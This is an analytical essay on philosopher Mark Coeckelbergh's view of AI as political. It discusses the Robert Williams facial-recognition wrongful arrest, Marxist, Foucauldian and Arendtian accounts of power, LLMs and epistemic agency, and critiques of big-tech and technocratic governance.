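# Mark Coeckelbergh on AI, power and big tech

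## Why does Mark Coeckelbergh treat AI as a political problem?

Mark Coeckelbergh, born in Leuven in 1975, is a Belgian philosopher of technology who has held the chair of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna since December 2015. He came to philosophy from political science. The university's two profiles of him list a master's degree in political science from Leuven (1997), an MA in social philosophy from East Anglia (1999) and a doctorate in philosophy from Birmingham (2003), with a period as a research officer in a mechanical engineering department in between. In 2018 he joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and his website also lists advisory bodies in Austria and Belgium and a seat on a United Nations scientific panel. He makes most of his argument about AI and politics in two books, *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022) and *Why AI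 Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024). The university's list of his 2026 publications includes a paper on technofascism, a chapter with Anthony Longo on whether artefacts have politics, and several interviews.

Most philosophical writing on the social effects of AI is called AI ethics, a field in which Coeckelbergh wrote a widely used textbook. His 2022 book starts from the argument that philosophers of technology usually judge technologies through ethics, while political philosophers have written little about AI, so centuries of debate about freedom, justice and democracy go unused. His main claim is that AI is "political through and through", a phrase central to Babushkina's (2023) review, *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making*. He writes that AI "transforms the conditions under which politics is done", a line Jordan quotes in his review, *The Political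 Philosophy of AI*, so the claim covers more than how governments use AI or pass laws about it.

The book has five chapters between its introduction and conclusion. They cover freedom; equality and justice; democracy; power; and non-humans (animals, the natural environment, and possibly AI systems themselves). In each, Coeckelbergh applies concepts from political philosophy to AI and then asks whether those concepts need to change. For instance, if a recommendation system steers what people want, defining freedom as doing what one wants without interference may no longer be enough.

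### The argument against neutrality

The view Coeckelbergh opposes is that technology is a mere tool and that only its users have politics. His first step is to deny that people fully control the tools they use. In Pondering AI's *The Philosophy of AI with Dr. Mark Coeckelbergh*, a podcast interview about the book, he contrasts a hammer with social media. Someone with a hammer knows the goal, drives in the nail and is done. A social movement that posts its message on a platform has a goal too, but recommendation algorithms then decide how far the message spreads and among whom, and the movement may end up adjusting what it says to what spreads. (That last point is an extension of his example, but it is the kind of thing he means when he says that technology shapes ends as well as serving them.)

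Coeckelbergh counts AI's effects, many of them unintended, as political because they "change the way we live together". They alter who can move about freely, whom institutions treat as an equal, who is heard and who is watched. Effects on elections are only the narrowest example. He deliberately defines political philosophy broadly, as being about power and not just about states and their citizens.

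From this, Coeckelbergh concludes that the design and ownership of AI are political questions. The conclusion also depends on a premise he accepts, that people could have built or organised the system differently. Gravity, by contrast, is not a political question because nobody can change it. The same premise answers the objection that nobody can be responsible for unintended effects. Once the effects are known, leaving the system unchanged is a decision that someone makes and can answer for.

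Coeckelbergh says in the interview that whether something counts as bias, and whether a given bias is wrong, depends on a theory of justice, though people often call an AI system biased as if that settled the matter. People may disagree about whether to aim for the same error rate for every group, the fewest errors overall, or extra protection for groups that institutions have treated badly in the past, and more data will not resolve that disagreement.

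Coeckelbergh calls the result "artificial power". His page for the book describes it as offering tools for dealing with "not only artificial intelligence but also artificial power", and he reused the phrase as the title of a later chapter, *Artificial Power* (2025). His point is that describing AI in terms of intelligence, meaning what the system can work out and how well, leaves out how it affects relations between people. AI gives some people power, takes it from others and shapes what both can do. The word "artificial" also fits because he insists in the book that humans give AI its power.

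### The arrest of Robert Williams

Coeckelbergh's book opens with the case of Robert Williams. On a Thursday afternoon in January 2020, the Detroit police phoned Williams at work and told him to come to the station to be arrested. He thought it was a prank. An hour later, two officers handcuffed him on his front lawn in Farmington Hills, Michigan, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Coeckelbergh takes the story from The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), and the details in that article matter more than his short retelling suggests.

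In October 2018 someone stole five watches, worth $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police used software to compare a still from the security video with a database of 49 million photographs. The software returned possible matches with confidence scores, including Williams's driving-licence photo. The examiner sent it to Detroit with a warning in bold capitals that it was an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest. Detroit officers put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop that day. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, says on its case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that she knew the thief only from the same poor footage. A detective then applied for a warrant and, the ACLU says, left out facts that would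 have shown the magistrate how unreliable both identifications were.

Police held Williams for 30 hours. In the interrogation room he put the still next to his face, and he recalls one detective saying to the other, "I guess the computer got it wrong." They did not let him go until the evening. Nobody had asked him where he was at the time of the theft. He later worked out that he had been driving home from work and had posted a video from the car.

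Coeckelbergh compares Williams to Josef K., the man in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* who is arrested one morning although he has done nothing wrong, and is executed without learning the charge. The comparison fits Williams's arrest, which the officers would not explain beyond showing a sheet of paper with the words "felony warrant" and "larceny". It fits less well after that, because Kafka's court offers K. no redress. Williams learned the accusation within a day, the prosecutor dropped the case two weeks later and eventually apologised, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

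Coeckelbergh suggests that cases like this one support a right to an explanation when institutions make decisions about people. If that means an explanation of the algorithm, it would have given Williams little more than a similarity score. He lacked an account of why the police thought that a similarity score and a second-hand line-up were enough. Babushkina reads the right more broadly, as the duty of whoever decides to give reasons for the decision. Her reading covers the detective as well as the software, and it is much more useful.

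A purely technical response would be to reduce the error rate. A 2019 federal study that included algorithms from both suppliers behind the Michigan system found that face recognition systems falsely identified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. One supplier told The New York Times that it had a new algorithm with smaller differences between groups. That would be an improvement, but better software would leave much of the case unchanged. Even if a system wrongly matched only one photo in a million, a search of 49 million photos would turn up about 49 innocent people, and what happened to them would depend on what the police did next. According to the ACLU, Detroit had no policy on face recognition when the search took place and had not trained its officers in the dangers.

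Accuracy also would not settle whether the state should have such a search at all. An ACLU lawyer described face recognition to the newspaper as "a threat to privacy when it works". That objection gets stronger as the software improves, because a perfect system would let the police identify any face on any camera.

Later cases suggest that the institutional problem persisted. By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Richard Dillon, one of those arrested, told Florida police that he had been more than 300 miles from the scene. They weighed the match against his alibi and arrested him. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, blames a lack of investigative rigour as well as faulty use of the software. In November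 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). According to the complaint, the department's own policy already said that a match was only a lead. The known cases reveal little about how often this happens, because nobody knows how many searches end well or how many people never find out that a match put them under suspicion. But they do show that a written warning, whether in Michigan or Kentucky, is weak protection.

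Considering who was harmed and what they are owed gets further than the technical response. On that basis, Detroit wronged Williams and owed him an apology and compensation. But most of the 2024 settlement concerns other people. Detroit police must now have independent evidence linking a suspect to a crime before they arrest anyone on a face recognition result, officers must have training, and an audit must cover every case since 2017 in which the department used the technology to obtain a warrant. These rules govern the power of the police over everyone in the city. Williams welcomed the safeguards but said that he and his supporters would prefer the police to "not use it at all", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). Compensating him doesn't meet that demand, because it concerns what a city should be able to do to its residents,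 and residents could reasonably disagree about that.

Coeckelbergh's contrast between ethics and politics depends on a narrow definition of ethics, since many ethicists, including him, write about institutions and justice. His point is strongest as a criticism of treating each case as a separate harm with its own remedy.

### Human choices without neutral tools

Someone who thinks technology is neutral can reasonably reply that the Williams case is about bad policing, and that blaming the computer excuses it. The software produced a lead, and the police ignored a warning, printed in capital letters on the report, that it was only a lead. Coeckelbergh partly agrees, since he blames bad police work as well as the system.

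The reply overlooks how the tool changed the work. Face recognition searches millions of people for those who most resemble an image. Police then ask a witness which of six people in a line-up most resembles the man in the image. If the resemblance was close enough to mislead the software, it may well mislead the witness too, so the line-up looks like an independent check but adds much less than it seems to. Williams would not have been in the line-up without the search. The officers remain responsible for what they did, but the search had already changed what a line-up could prove. Coeckelbergh says something similar about guns in the podcast interview. They have a "more than instrumental role" because they shape how people deal with one another, and that is compatible with holding the person who fires one responsible.

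Coeckelbergh also rejects technological determinism, the view that technology alone determines how society develops, although denying that technology is neutral can lead to it. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an April 2026 interview with Hulstaert for the Belgian magazine *Knack*, he said that he is no "technodeterminist", that technology results from human choices and is not a force of nature, and that people can still intervene together. In the same answer he said that the idea of political neutrality has to go, because technology creates new power relations and dependencies.

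Coeckelbergh's two statements are consistent because the people who make the choices he has in mind are mostly not the people who live with the results. A state agency bought the Michigan system, companies in Japan and Colorado wrote its algorithms, and Williams was involved only because he held a driving licence. He had to take the system as given, much like the road layout, and the view that technology is neutral overlooks how little say he had in it. Determinism overlooks that other people could change the system.

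Coeckelbergh has predecessors in treating technology as political. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in a 1980 essay that artefacts can have politics. His best-known example was Robert Moses's low bridges in New York, which let cars through but kept out buses and so, in Winner's account, helped maintain racial segregation. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the tradition of critical theory, objected to treating Technology as one all-binding force and looked instead at the different ways people take up particular technologies in particular societies. Before AI became his main subject, Coeckelbergh worked on Winner's question in *The Public Thing* (2009), a paper that drew on Hannah Arendt and Bruno Latour.

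### Does the claim distinguish anything?

Under this broad definition, calling AI political may tell us nothing about AI in particular. If everything that changes how people live together is political, then so are lifts, refrigerators and e-mail. Coeckelbergh would probably accept these examples. He told Hulstaert that e-mail once looked like a liberation and has become a source of constant pressure for many people. If he does accept them, his thesis only refutes the view that technology is neutral, and doesn't explain how a spam filter differs politically from a police database.

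Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, partly answer this question by distinguishing ways in which artefacts can be political. They take from the sociologist Jenny Davis a scale of strength, on which an artefact may prevent an action or only discourage it. They add a distinction between stable artefacts and changing ones. A bridge keeps out the same buses every day, and it can discriminate this consistently because it is durable. A social media algorithm constantly adjusts to what its users do, so the conditions under which people meet keep changing. A citizen can photograph a bridge and take the picture to a council meeting, but a feed that differs for every user is much harder to show to anyone. Longo and Coeckelbergh leave this practical difference largely unexplored.

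These distinctions describe how a technology is political, but not how much it matters or to whom. Seth Lazar, another philosopher who works on AI and power, begins from the narrower claim that some people are using AI to exercise power over others, as MINT Lab's *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* summarises it. This claim has the advantage that it can be false of a particular system, so checking it means finding out who is exercising power over whom.

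For any given system, Coeckelbergh has to say who gains power over whom, by what mechanism, compared with what came before, and whether the people subject to that power can do anything about it. He can do this for the Williams case. The police gained the ability to search for a face among 49 million photographs, Black and Asian people faced a higher risk of a false match, and Williams could contest the result only after a night in a cell, with help from lawyers whom most people in his position never meet.

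The book is not often this detailed. Jordan praises the opening example but regrets that later chapters tend to offer references instead of developed cases. Babushkina similarly objects that one of the book's central images, AI as a "choreographer" of human movement and feeling, remains a metaphor without specific implications. The argument therefore depends on Coeckelbergh's accounts of how power works, for which he turns mainly to Marx, Foucault and Arendt.

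## What do Marx, Foucault and Arendt reveal about AI and power?

The chapter on power in Coeckelbergh's 2022 book opens with a general framework, because people use the word "power" for several different things. The framework has four kinds of power, taken from the philosopher Faridun Sattarov. Episodic power is what one party exercises over another on a particular occasion, for instance through threats or manipulation. Dispositional power is the capacity to do something, whether or not anyone uses it. Systemic power lies in institutions and economic arrangements that favour some people before anyone acts. Constitutive power shapes people themselves, including what they want and who they think they are.

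Uzuegbunam's (2024) review, *Mark Coeckelbergh, The Political Philosophy of AI*, gives examples of four kinds of power. A platform that manipulates a user with a tailored advertisement exercises episodic power. Personalised lessons give a student dispositional power. Owning and controlling data creates systemic power, and curated feeds have constitutive power when they affect how people see themselves and others. A single system can involve all four. The tutoring program that helps the student may also collect data for its owner and lead her to define herself by her score.

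The framework classifies cases but doesn't explain why power ends up where it does. Coeckelbergh turns to Marx to explain systemic power and to Foucault to explain constitutive power. He discusses Arendt in his chapter on democracy, but her idea of power doesn't fit any of the framework's four kinds well. In *On Violence* (1970), she defined power as the human ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group does. By that definition, a technology can destroy power without giving it to anyone.

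### Marx and the ownership of machines

In Marx's theory of exploitation, workers own no factories, so they have to sell their capacity to work to people who do. Suppose a worker spends ten hours at a machine and in six of them produces value equal to her wage. The owner keeps the value she produces in the other four, which Marx calls surplus value. The ratio of unpaid to paid labour (4/6, or about 67%) measures how far the owner exploits her. The owner can do this without breaking the contract, because his advantage comes from owning the factory. A faster machine doesn't necessarily change this, since the owner keeps the extra output if her hours and wage stay the same.

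Marx also wrote about the knowledge that goes into machines. *Critical Perspectives on Digital Capitalism* quotes a passage from his notebooks of 1857–58 in which he wrote that general social knowledge had become "a direct force of production". Generative AI is a good modern example, because companies train models on text and images that millions of people made for other purposes, then charge for access to the models.

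Coeckelbergh describes AI as a tool of a wider system he calls "technocapitalism". He argues that platform users do unpaid digital labour because their posts and clicks supply the data that make the service profitable. He also writes about self-exploitation, where people drive themselves without a boss. An example would be a freelancer who checks her ratings at midnight and then works another hour.

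In Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, a company's business model is to collect more data about behaviour than its service needs, predict what users will do, and sell those predictions to advertisers. Reliable predictions are worth more, so the company also has a reason to steer users towards what it predicted. Uzuegbunam reports that Coeckelbergh sees this as a threat to collective political autonomy as well as personal autonomy.

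The comparison with factory work is weaker than the phrase "digital labour" suggests. Someone scrolling through videos has not sold her working time and will not lose her livelihood if she stops. Zuboff treats users as a source of raw material, not as workers. The difference matters because exploited workers can demand better pay, while people whose behaviour a company harvests may simply want the company to stop. Marx's theory is a much better fit for people who label training data or drive for an app.

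Unlike Foucault and Arendt, Marx explains why the gains from AI can go to one side even if every engineer and manager involved is decent. He is less helpful when profit isn't the main motive. For example, the companies that supplied Michigan's face recognition software wanted to sell it, but the Detroit police who arrested Robert Williams were not trying to make money from him.

### Foucault on being watched

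In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault discusses the panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Prisoners live in a ring of lit cells around a tower and cannot see whether a guard is inside it. Since a guard may be watching at any moment, they start to watch themselves, even when the tower is empty. Foucault thought that schools, barracks and factories worked in a similar way. They observe people, compare them with a norm and keep a record, and in time people judge themselves by that norm.

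Coeckelbergh applies this to data. A fitness watch or a productivity score sets a norm, and users do much to enforce it on themselves. Classification also matters because institutions act on the categories that software assigns to people. Babushkina argues that when an algorithm is used to make a decision about someone, it determines which information about her counts. Her own intentions and needs are therefore left out, and she cannot control how the decision-maker sees her.

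For Foucault, power also produces things. School discipline, for example, produces pupils who can read. Coeckelbergh draws on this idea to say that AI can empower people, for instance when social media give them new ways to form and present themselves. He also discusses "sousveillance", in which citizens watch and record the authorities. Uzuegbunam notes that this can also invade privacy. For example, a bystander who films an arrest also films the person being arrested.

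The panopticon only works on people who know that someone may be watching. Williams could not have adjusted his behaviour to a search of driving-licence photos that he knew nothing about. Much commercial profiling is just as invisible, and often works better that way, because people who know what a system measures can game it. Foucault's account is therefore strongest where people can see their scores, and Coeckelbergh needs Zuboff to explain hidden prediction. But Foucault can explain more easily than Marx why a runner will buy a device that monitors her when no boss requires it.

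### Arendt on loneliness, facts and not thinking

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt asked what had made Nazi and Stalinist rule possible. Part of her answer was loneliness, by which she meant the loss of a world shared with others, where people can check their own experience against someone else's. An ideology appeals to lonely people because it explains everything from one premise and doesn't need confirmation from other people.

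Coeckelbergh argues that the danger of totalitarianism through technology points to older problems of modern society, loneliness and lack of trust, and that an ethics focused on harm to individuals misses them. In a talk published by Oxford Podcasts (2023), he also set his question about AI and democracy against a tendency towards authoritarianism "even in countries that pretend to be democracies". AI can make loneliness and distrust worse without having created them. Jordan points out that Coeckelbergh also asks whether AI could help produce the conditions in which democracy does well. The question is fair, because software that translates a conversation can bring people together. Many lonely societies have also stayed democratic, so Arendt's conditions are better read as risk factors than as a forecast.

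Arendt's other famous idea, the banality of evil, is that people can do grave wrong without wicked motives if they follow a procedure instead of thinking. She drew it from the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. He struck her as a man who repeated official phrases and never considered his work from anyone else's point of view. Historians have since shown that Eichmann was a more committed Nazi than she thought, but the idea doesn't depend on him. Coeckelbergh sees this danger where companies use AI to manipulate people and bureaucracies use it to manage them. An official who wrongly refuses someone a benefit because of a risk score is not Eichmann, but neither official has to picture the person affected, and how much harm follows depends on what the institution does.

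### Control over one's beliefs

Arendt also runs through Coeckelbergh's work on knowledge and democracy. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, quotes her view that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is not the convinced Nazi but someone for whom "the distinction between fact and fiction" no longer exists. His central concept is epistemic agency, the control that people have over forming and revising their beliefs. The revising half gets a paper of its own, *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025). He lists five ways in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may put truth at risk:

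- Models produce falsehoods, by accident or because a campaigner wants them to, and people believe them.
- So much doubtful material circulates that people can no longer tell what is true even when they try.
- People hear only what their own group believes and stop revising their views.
- People stop caring whether anything is true, and the best rhetoric wins.
- Models trained on old text, and increasingly on the output of other models, keep returning the opinions of the past, so new preferences and unwritten knowledge never reach public debate.

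How much this matters depends on what democracy is for. The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a method for choosing which elite governs, which badly informed voters can still do. Jürgen Habermas wanted citizens to reason together in public, which requires some shared facts. Coeckelbergh sympathizes with the more demanding theories, though he accepts that democracies struggled with truth long before chatbots.

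The five risks are not equally convincing. Coeckelbergh says that language models are made to produce convincing text without aiming at truth, but he also says that their developers generally want true output. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, and chatbots search the web. This weakens both the claim that models are made without aiming at truth and the worry that they are stuck in the past. But the web is filling up with AI-generated material. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief from a research centre in Prague, shows a Google image search for "baby peacock" that mixes photographs with AI-generated pictures, so anyone who doesn't already know what a peacock chick looks like will struggle to find out.

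In a 2026 paper in the journal *Synthese*, Coeckelbergh and the philosophers John Dorsch and Tillmann Vierkant wrote about algorithms that maximise engagement. Dorsch also worked on the Prague brief, which describes one way such algorithms may affect belief. The algorithms repeatedly show people striking, emotional claims that agree with what they already think, and people then take familiarity and strong feeling as signs of truth. According to CETEP, even passively consuming political content may make people more confident in their opinions and less willing to compromise. This could happen even if every post were accurate, so fact-checking would not prevent it.

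Evidence from recent elections is less alarming. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), found that half of the 78 uses of AI it examined in elections around the world had no deceptive purpose, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different material, but the researchers found no significant change in their polarisation or political knowledge.

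These findings count against the claim that AI-made falsehoods are already deciding elections, and they cast some doubt on the claim that feeds polarise people. They are weaker evidence about slow effects, since three months on a different feed cannot undo ten years on the old one. Election results also don't show whether voters made up their own minds, so they don't refute Coeckelbergh's claim about epistemic agency, but this also makes the claim hard to test.

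Experiments on changing beliefs come closer to testing Coeckelbergh's claims. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This counts against Coeckelbergh's suggestion that the technology discourages people from revising their beliefs. But his description of language models as "rhetoric machines" fits the findings of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Together, the studies suggest that a model's effect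 on users' beliefs depends heavily on what the people in charge tune it to do, and so on who those people are.

Accurate information may not be enough to save democracy. *Striking a Balance* (Blog of the APA, 2025) questions the popular idea that cleaning up the media and improving how people consume information would be most of what it takes. Arendt gives a reason to doubt this idea, since well-informed people who never meet still cannot act together.

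### An invented case

This invented case shows how the three accounts differ. Marta collects orders in a warehouse. A handheld scanner tells her which shelf to go to next and how many seconds she has, and software compares her speed with everyone else's. When a supervisor moves her to an aisle of heavy goods, her speed drops, and the software puts her on a list of people it recommends dismissing. Her manager, who has forty names to get through before lunch, dismisses her.

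A Marxist would ask who gains. The company gets more orders out of each hour it pays for. It also owns the record of Marta's movements and could use it to design a robot to replace her. She cannot take that record to her next employer.

Foucault would be more interested in the months before Marta lost her job. She had stopped taking water breaks and chatting to colleagues, and because she had come to think of a slow day as a personal failing, the company hardly needed a supervisor.

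Arendt shifts attention to the manager. He could have asked why Marta had slowed down, and someone would have told him about the aisle. If the only reason he can give for dismissing her is that she was on the list, he has followed a procedure without using his own judgment. Arendt would also notice that the workers don't chat, since people who never talk to each other will find it hard to object together.

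The complaints are separate, since fixing one can leave another in place. If the workers owned the warehouse, most of the Marxist objection would disappear, but Marta might still skip her breaks. If the manager had an hour to consider each name, he could judge properly, but the pace of work would stay the same. Fixing one complaint can also make another worse. Showing Marta her score every day would let her contest it, but it would also give her another reason to police herself.

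### Do the three accounts fit together?

Marx tied power to ownership, so one class has it and another lacks it. Foucault denied that power is a possession and thought it exists only when people exercise it, in relations that run throughout society. The two views conflict less than they seem to in the warehouse. The company owns the scanners and the database, but these give it power over Marta only because she and everyone around her act on them every day. If all the workers ignored their scanners, ownership would give the company much less power. They don't, partly because ownership also lets the company stop their wages.

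The conflict over the self is harder to settle. Epistemic agency requires that a person's beliefs can be more or less her own. Foucault thought that schools and other institutions had already shaped the person who does the judging, which leaves no untouched self for AI to manipulate. Coeckelbergh calls control over one's beliefs an Enlightenment idea and mostly relies on it. One way out is CETEP's definition of cognitive agency as "not simply an individual capacity" but dependent on the surroundings in which people come across information. We can then ask how much more easily people can change their minds in one setting than in another, without assuming that anyone ever formed their beliefs alone.

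Coeckelbergh's own approach, which he calls "technoperformance", might also connect the theories. In *Technoperformances*, Coeckelbergh (2019) uses metaphors from dance, theatre and music to describe using technology as something people do with their bodies, with others and over time. In the 2022 book he applies this approach to power, arguing that technology increasingly organises how people move, act and feel, though humans always take part in the performance. Babushkina thinks the metaphor leaves more room for the human role than some rival theories do, and stresses that Coeckelbergh does not mean that technology is a puppeteer with its own plans.

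The metaphor suits Marta's job unusually well because the scanner sets her route and tempo. It describes the company's equipment and her self-discipline together, and it leaves open that she may improvise or refuse. Technoperformance is useful for describing what happens between people and machines, but Coeckelbergh still needs Marx to explain who arranged the work this way and who profits from it.

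The book has little room to work through such conflicts. Jordan complains that it moves very quickly, giving Hegel's master-slave dialectic, for example, a single sentence before turning to Marx. He thinks newcomers need a more introductory book, although Schmidt, another reviewer, calls this one a "much-needed introduction" to relating political philosophy to the study of technology. Uzuegbunam would like concrete recommendations and more perspectives from marginalised groups in other parts of the world.

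Babushkina's main objection is that the book assumes AI systems offer a kind of knowledge, when their output may be false, meaningless or open to the wrong interpretation. This matters for combining the theories. Foucault was interested in what institutions treat as knowledge, and a false score can have as much power as a true one, but Coeckelbergh's later work on democracy depends on the difference between true and false. Even correct data can leave out what matters. Marta's manager knew her speed to the second but couldn't tell from it why she had slowed down. Babushkina says the book leaves the relationship between data, information and knowledge "largely unexplored", and she wanted a detailed analysis of it.

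## Why does he object to the power of big tech and of experts?

In his recent work Coeckelbergh criticizes individuals as well as structures, and one of these individuals is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The night before his April 2026 interview with Hulstaert, Coeckelbergh shared a video on X in which Altman imagined AI as a basic service that private companies sell by the meter, like water or electricity. Coeckelbergh replied that he saw a future in which AI serves the general interest and society does not let people like Altman make money from "our shared knowledge, intelligence and communication".

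Coeckelbergh's complaint is partly about ownership, much as Marx's was, and partly about who decides. The obvious answer on ownership is that although companies train models on what other people wrote, they also pay for chips, electricity and engineers, which somebody would have to pay for under any system. The complaint about who decides is harder to answer, and Altman's comparison of AI to a utility makes it harder still. In many places a regulator caps water companies' prices and the companies must supply every household. Elsewhere the town owns the waterworks. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously should expect far more public control over AI companies than there is now.

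Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that Altman can make sweeping statements about the future of society and also build that future, without any democratic check. In the United States, private money influences politics and a small number of companies develop the technology, so in his view billionaires largely decide the future. He said people used to dismiss this as left-wing ideology, but AI has made it concrete.

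Peter Thiel, the founder of PayPal, used his fortune to help bring down the tabloid *Gawker*. *Peter Thiel, the tech oligarch who believes in the Antichrist* (González, 2026), a profile that the University of Vienna lists among Coeckelbergh's press pieces, retells the story. *Gawker* had mocked Thiel for years and outed him as gay. When the wrestler Hulk Hogan sued it for publishing a sexual video of him, Thiel secretly paid Hogan's lawyers. Hogan won $140 million in 2016 and *Gawker* collapsed. Although a jury decided the case and Hogan had a real grievance, the publication closed partly because one rich man wanted revenge, and the public did not know at the time that he was involved.

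"Without any democratic check" is still too strong. Courts can fine AI companies, and the European Union has its AI Act, though Coeckelbergh says the present European Commission is weakening it while big tech grows more powerful. Customers can also cancel their subscriptions, but that doesn't stop an employer from using AI to screen applicants. His claim holds best for the large choices that the law leaves to companies, such as what to build and how fast to build it.

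He also refuses to sort companies into good and bad ones. Hulstaert asked whether Anthropic was more ethical than OpenAI. Anthropic had reportedly refused on ethical grounds to give the Pentagon full access to its technology, and OpenAI had then taken over the contract. Coeckelbergh replied that the military had used Anthropic's technology too, for instance to select targets in Venezuela and Iran, and that the company had trained its model on his books without asking him. He added that an ethical stance is often also strategic. That may be true, but Anthropic lost a contract over its stance, and if critics give no credit for that, companies have less reason to behave well. His better point is that a company with admirable values would still be making decisions for people who never chose it.

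### Creating the problem and selling the solution

Coeckelbergh (2024) argues in *The case for global governance of AI* that people like Altman create a problem and then offer to sell everyone the solution, which he thinks puts them in "a unique undemocratic position of power". The problem he has in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI comparable to human intelligence, and the fear that it or something more capable could wipe people out. Altman had called for coordinated international regulation and compared AI with nuclear technology, yet OpenAI and other large companies had also complained that the EU's AI Act might hold back innovation. Coeckelbergh guesses that the industry wants rules because they bring certainty, and he warns that big tech may come to monopolise both the development and the regulation of AI.

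Coeckelbergh says little about how a company could monopolise regulation, but it would probably happen in fairly ordinary ways. Officials who want to know what a new model can do have to ask the company that built it, and the company's own tests then become the starting point for the official standard. Expensive rules can also protect companies that can afford them from competition. If a licence required $20 million worth of testing, a company that spends billions on its models could easily pay, but a university group could not afford to apply.

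Coeckelbergh was sceptical about AGI, adding "if such a thing would ever exist". He pointed out that scientists disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate and whether AI threatens human survival. He asked whether the comparison with nuclear weapons distracts people from known risks. He was also "very concerned" that talk of extinction was already influencing policy in Washington and Brussels.

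This confuses whether a warning is true with who gains from it. A roofer who says that a roof is about to fall in will earn money from repairing it, but the roof may still fall in. Self-interest is a good reason to get a second opinion, and in this case there were plenty. One came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology whom Coeckelbergh names alongside Altman. Hinton had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

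The doubt about AGI looks much weaker now. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, which is how people who predicted an acceleration expected it to begin. This doesn't prove that AI will threaten human survival, but a policy that set AGI aside because it might never exist would now be hard to defend.

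Coeckelbergh could give up his doubt and still object to Altman's power. The objection gets stronger if Altman is right about the danger, because the people racing to build the technology would then be deciding how much risk everyone else bears. Coeckelbergh comes close to saying this when he insists that his case for global governance holds with or without AGI.

### Myth and inevitability

Coeckelbergh's 2026 book *Artificial Religion: On AI, Myth, and Power* links myths about technology to power. A 2025 post on the APA Blog, a site for professional philosophers, describes one way such a myth can give people power. It traces the symbolic power of tech billionaires to an image of technology "as sheer unstoppable force". If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, there is no point in asking whether to build it, only who should, and the people already building it can answer that they should. Prophecies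 of doom and promises of paradise can both have this effect. Coeckelbergh's view that technology results from human choices contradicts the premise that AGI is inevitable.

Thiel uses religious language literally. González reports that in late September 2026 Thiel took part in a lecture series in Nashville, where he warned about the "Antichrist" and the dangers of regulating AI. It is difficult to negotiate the details of a safety rule with someone who associates such rules with the end of the world.

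But calling talk of AGI a myth does not refute it. A forecast can sound religious and still rest on good evidence, so someone has to look at the evidence.

### What experts cannot settle

Coeckelbergh's objection to technocracy does not depend on anyone being greedy. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2024) notes that nearly everyone agrees AI should serve the common good, including the United Nations' advisory body on AI, OpenAI and a House of Lords committee. He then asks what the common good is and who gets to define it.

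For Aristotle, the common good was the flourishing of a political community and its members, and a tyrant who used the community for his own benefit corrupted it. Modern philosophers disagree about how to find out what the common good requires. Defenders of substantive theories think they can define it in advance, for example from human needs. Defenders of procedural theories reply that people have different ideas of a good life, so they have to work out an answer together through fair procedures and keep it open to challenge. The philosopher Philip Pettit speaks of "contestatory democracy", in which citizens can contest laws and their representatives' decisions.

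Coeckelbergh thinks people can agree in general on goods such as security, a clean environment and a fair society. But they will disagree about what security requires and how much freedom to give up for it, and technical knowledge doesn't settle that. They also have to decide whether to consider the good of a town, a nation or humanity, and he argues that they must include migrants and asylum seekers who are not citizens. Finally, they have to decide how far ahead to look. Someone who considers the next ten thousand years will want to spend much more on preventing human extinction than someone who considers the next thirty, even if the two agree on every probability.

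People therefore have to argue politically about what the common good means before they turn the principle that AI should serve it into a particular law or design. The democratic deficit arises because governments and companies skip that argument, which Coeckelbergh calls taking a "technocratic shortcut". Chief executives and boards decide what the common good means for systems like ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people or more use. Coeckelbergh also notes that people in Britain and America often take serving the common good to mean self-regulation and philanthropy. He cites a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant share of their profits. The public might receive a great deal of money under such a scheme and still have no say in how the companies earned it.

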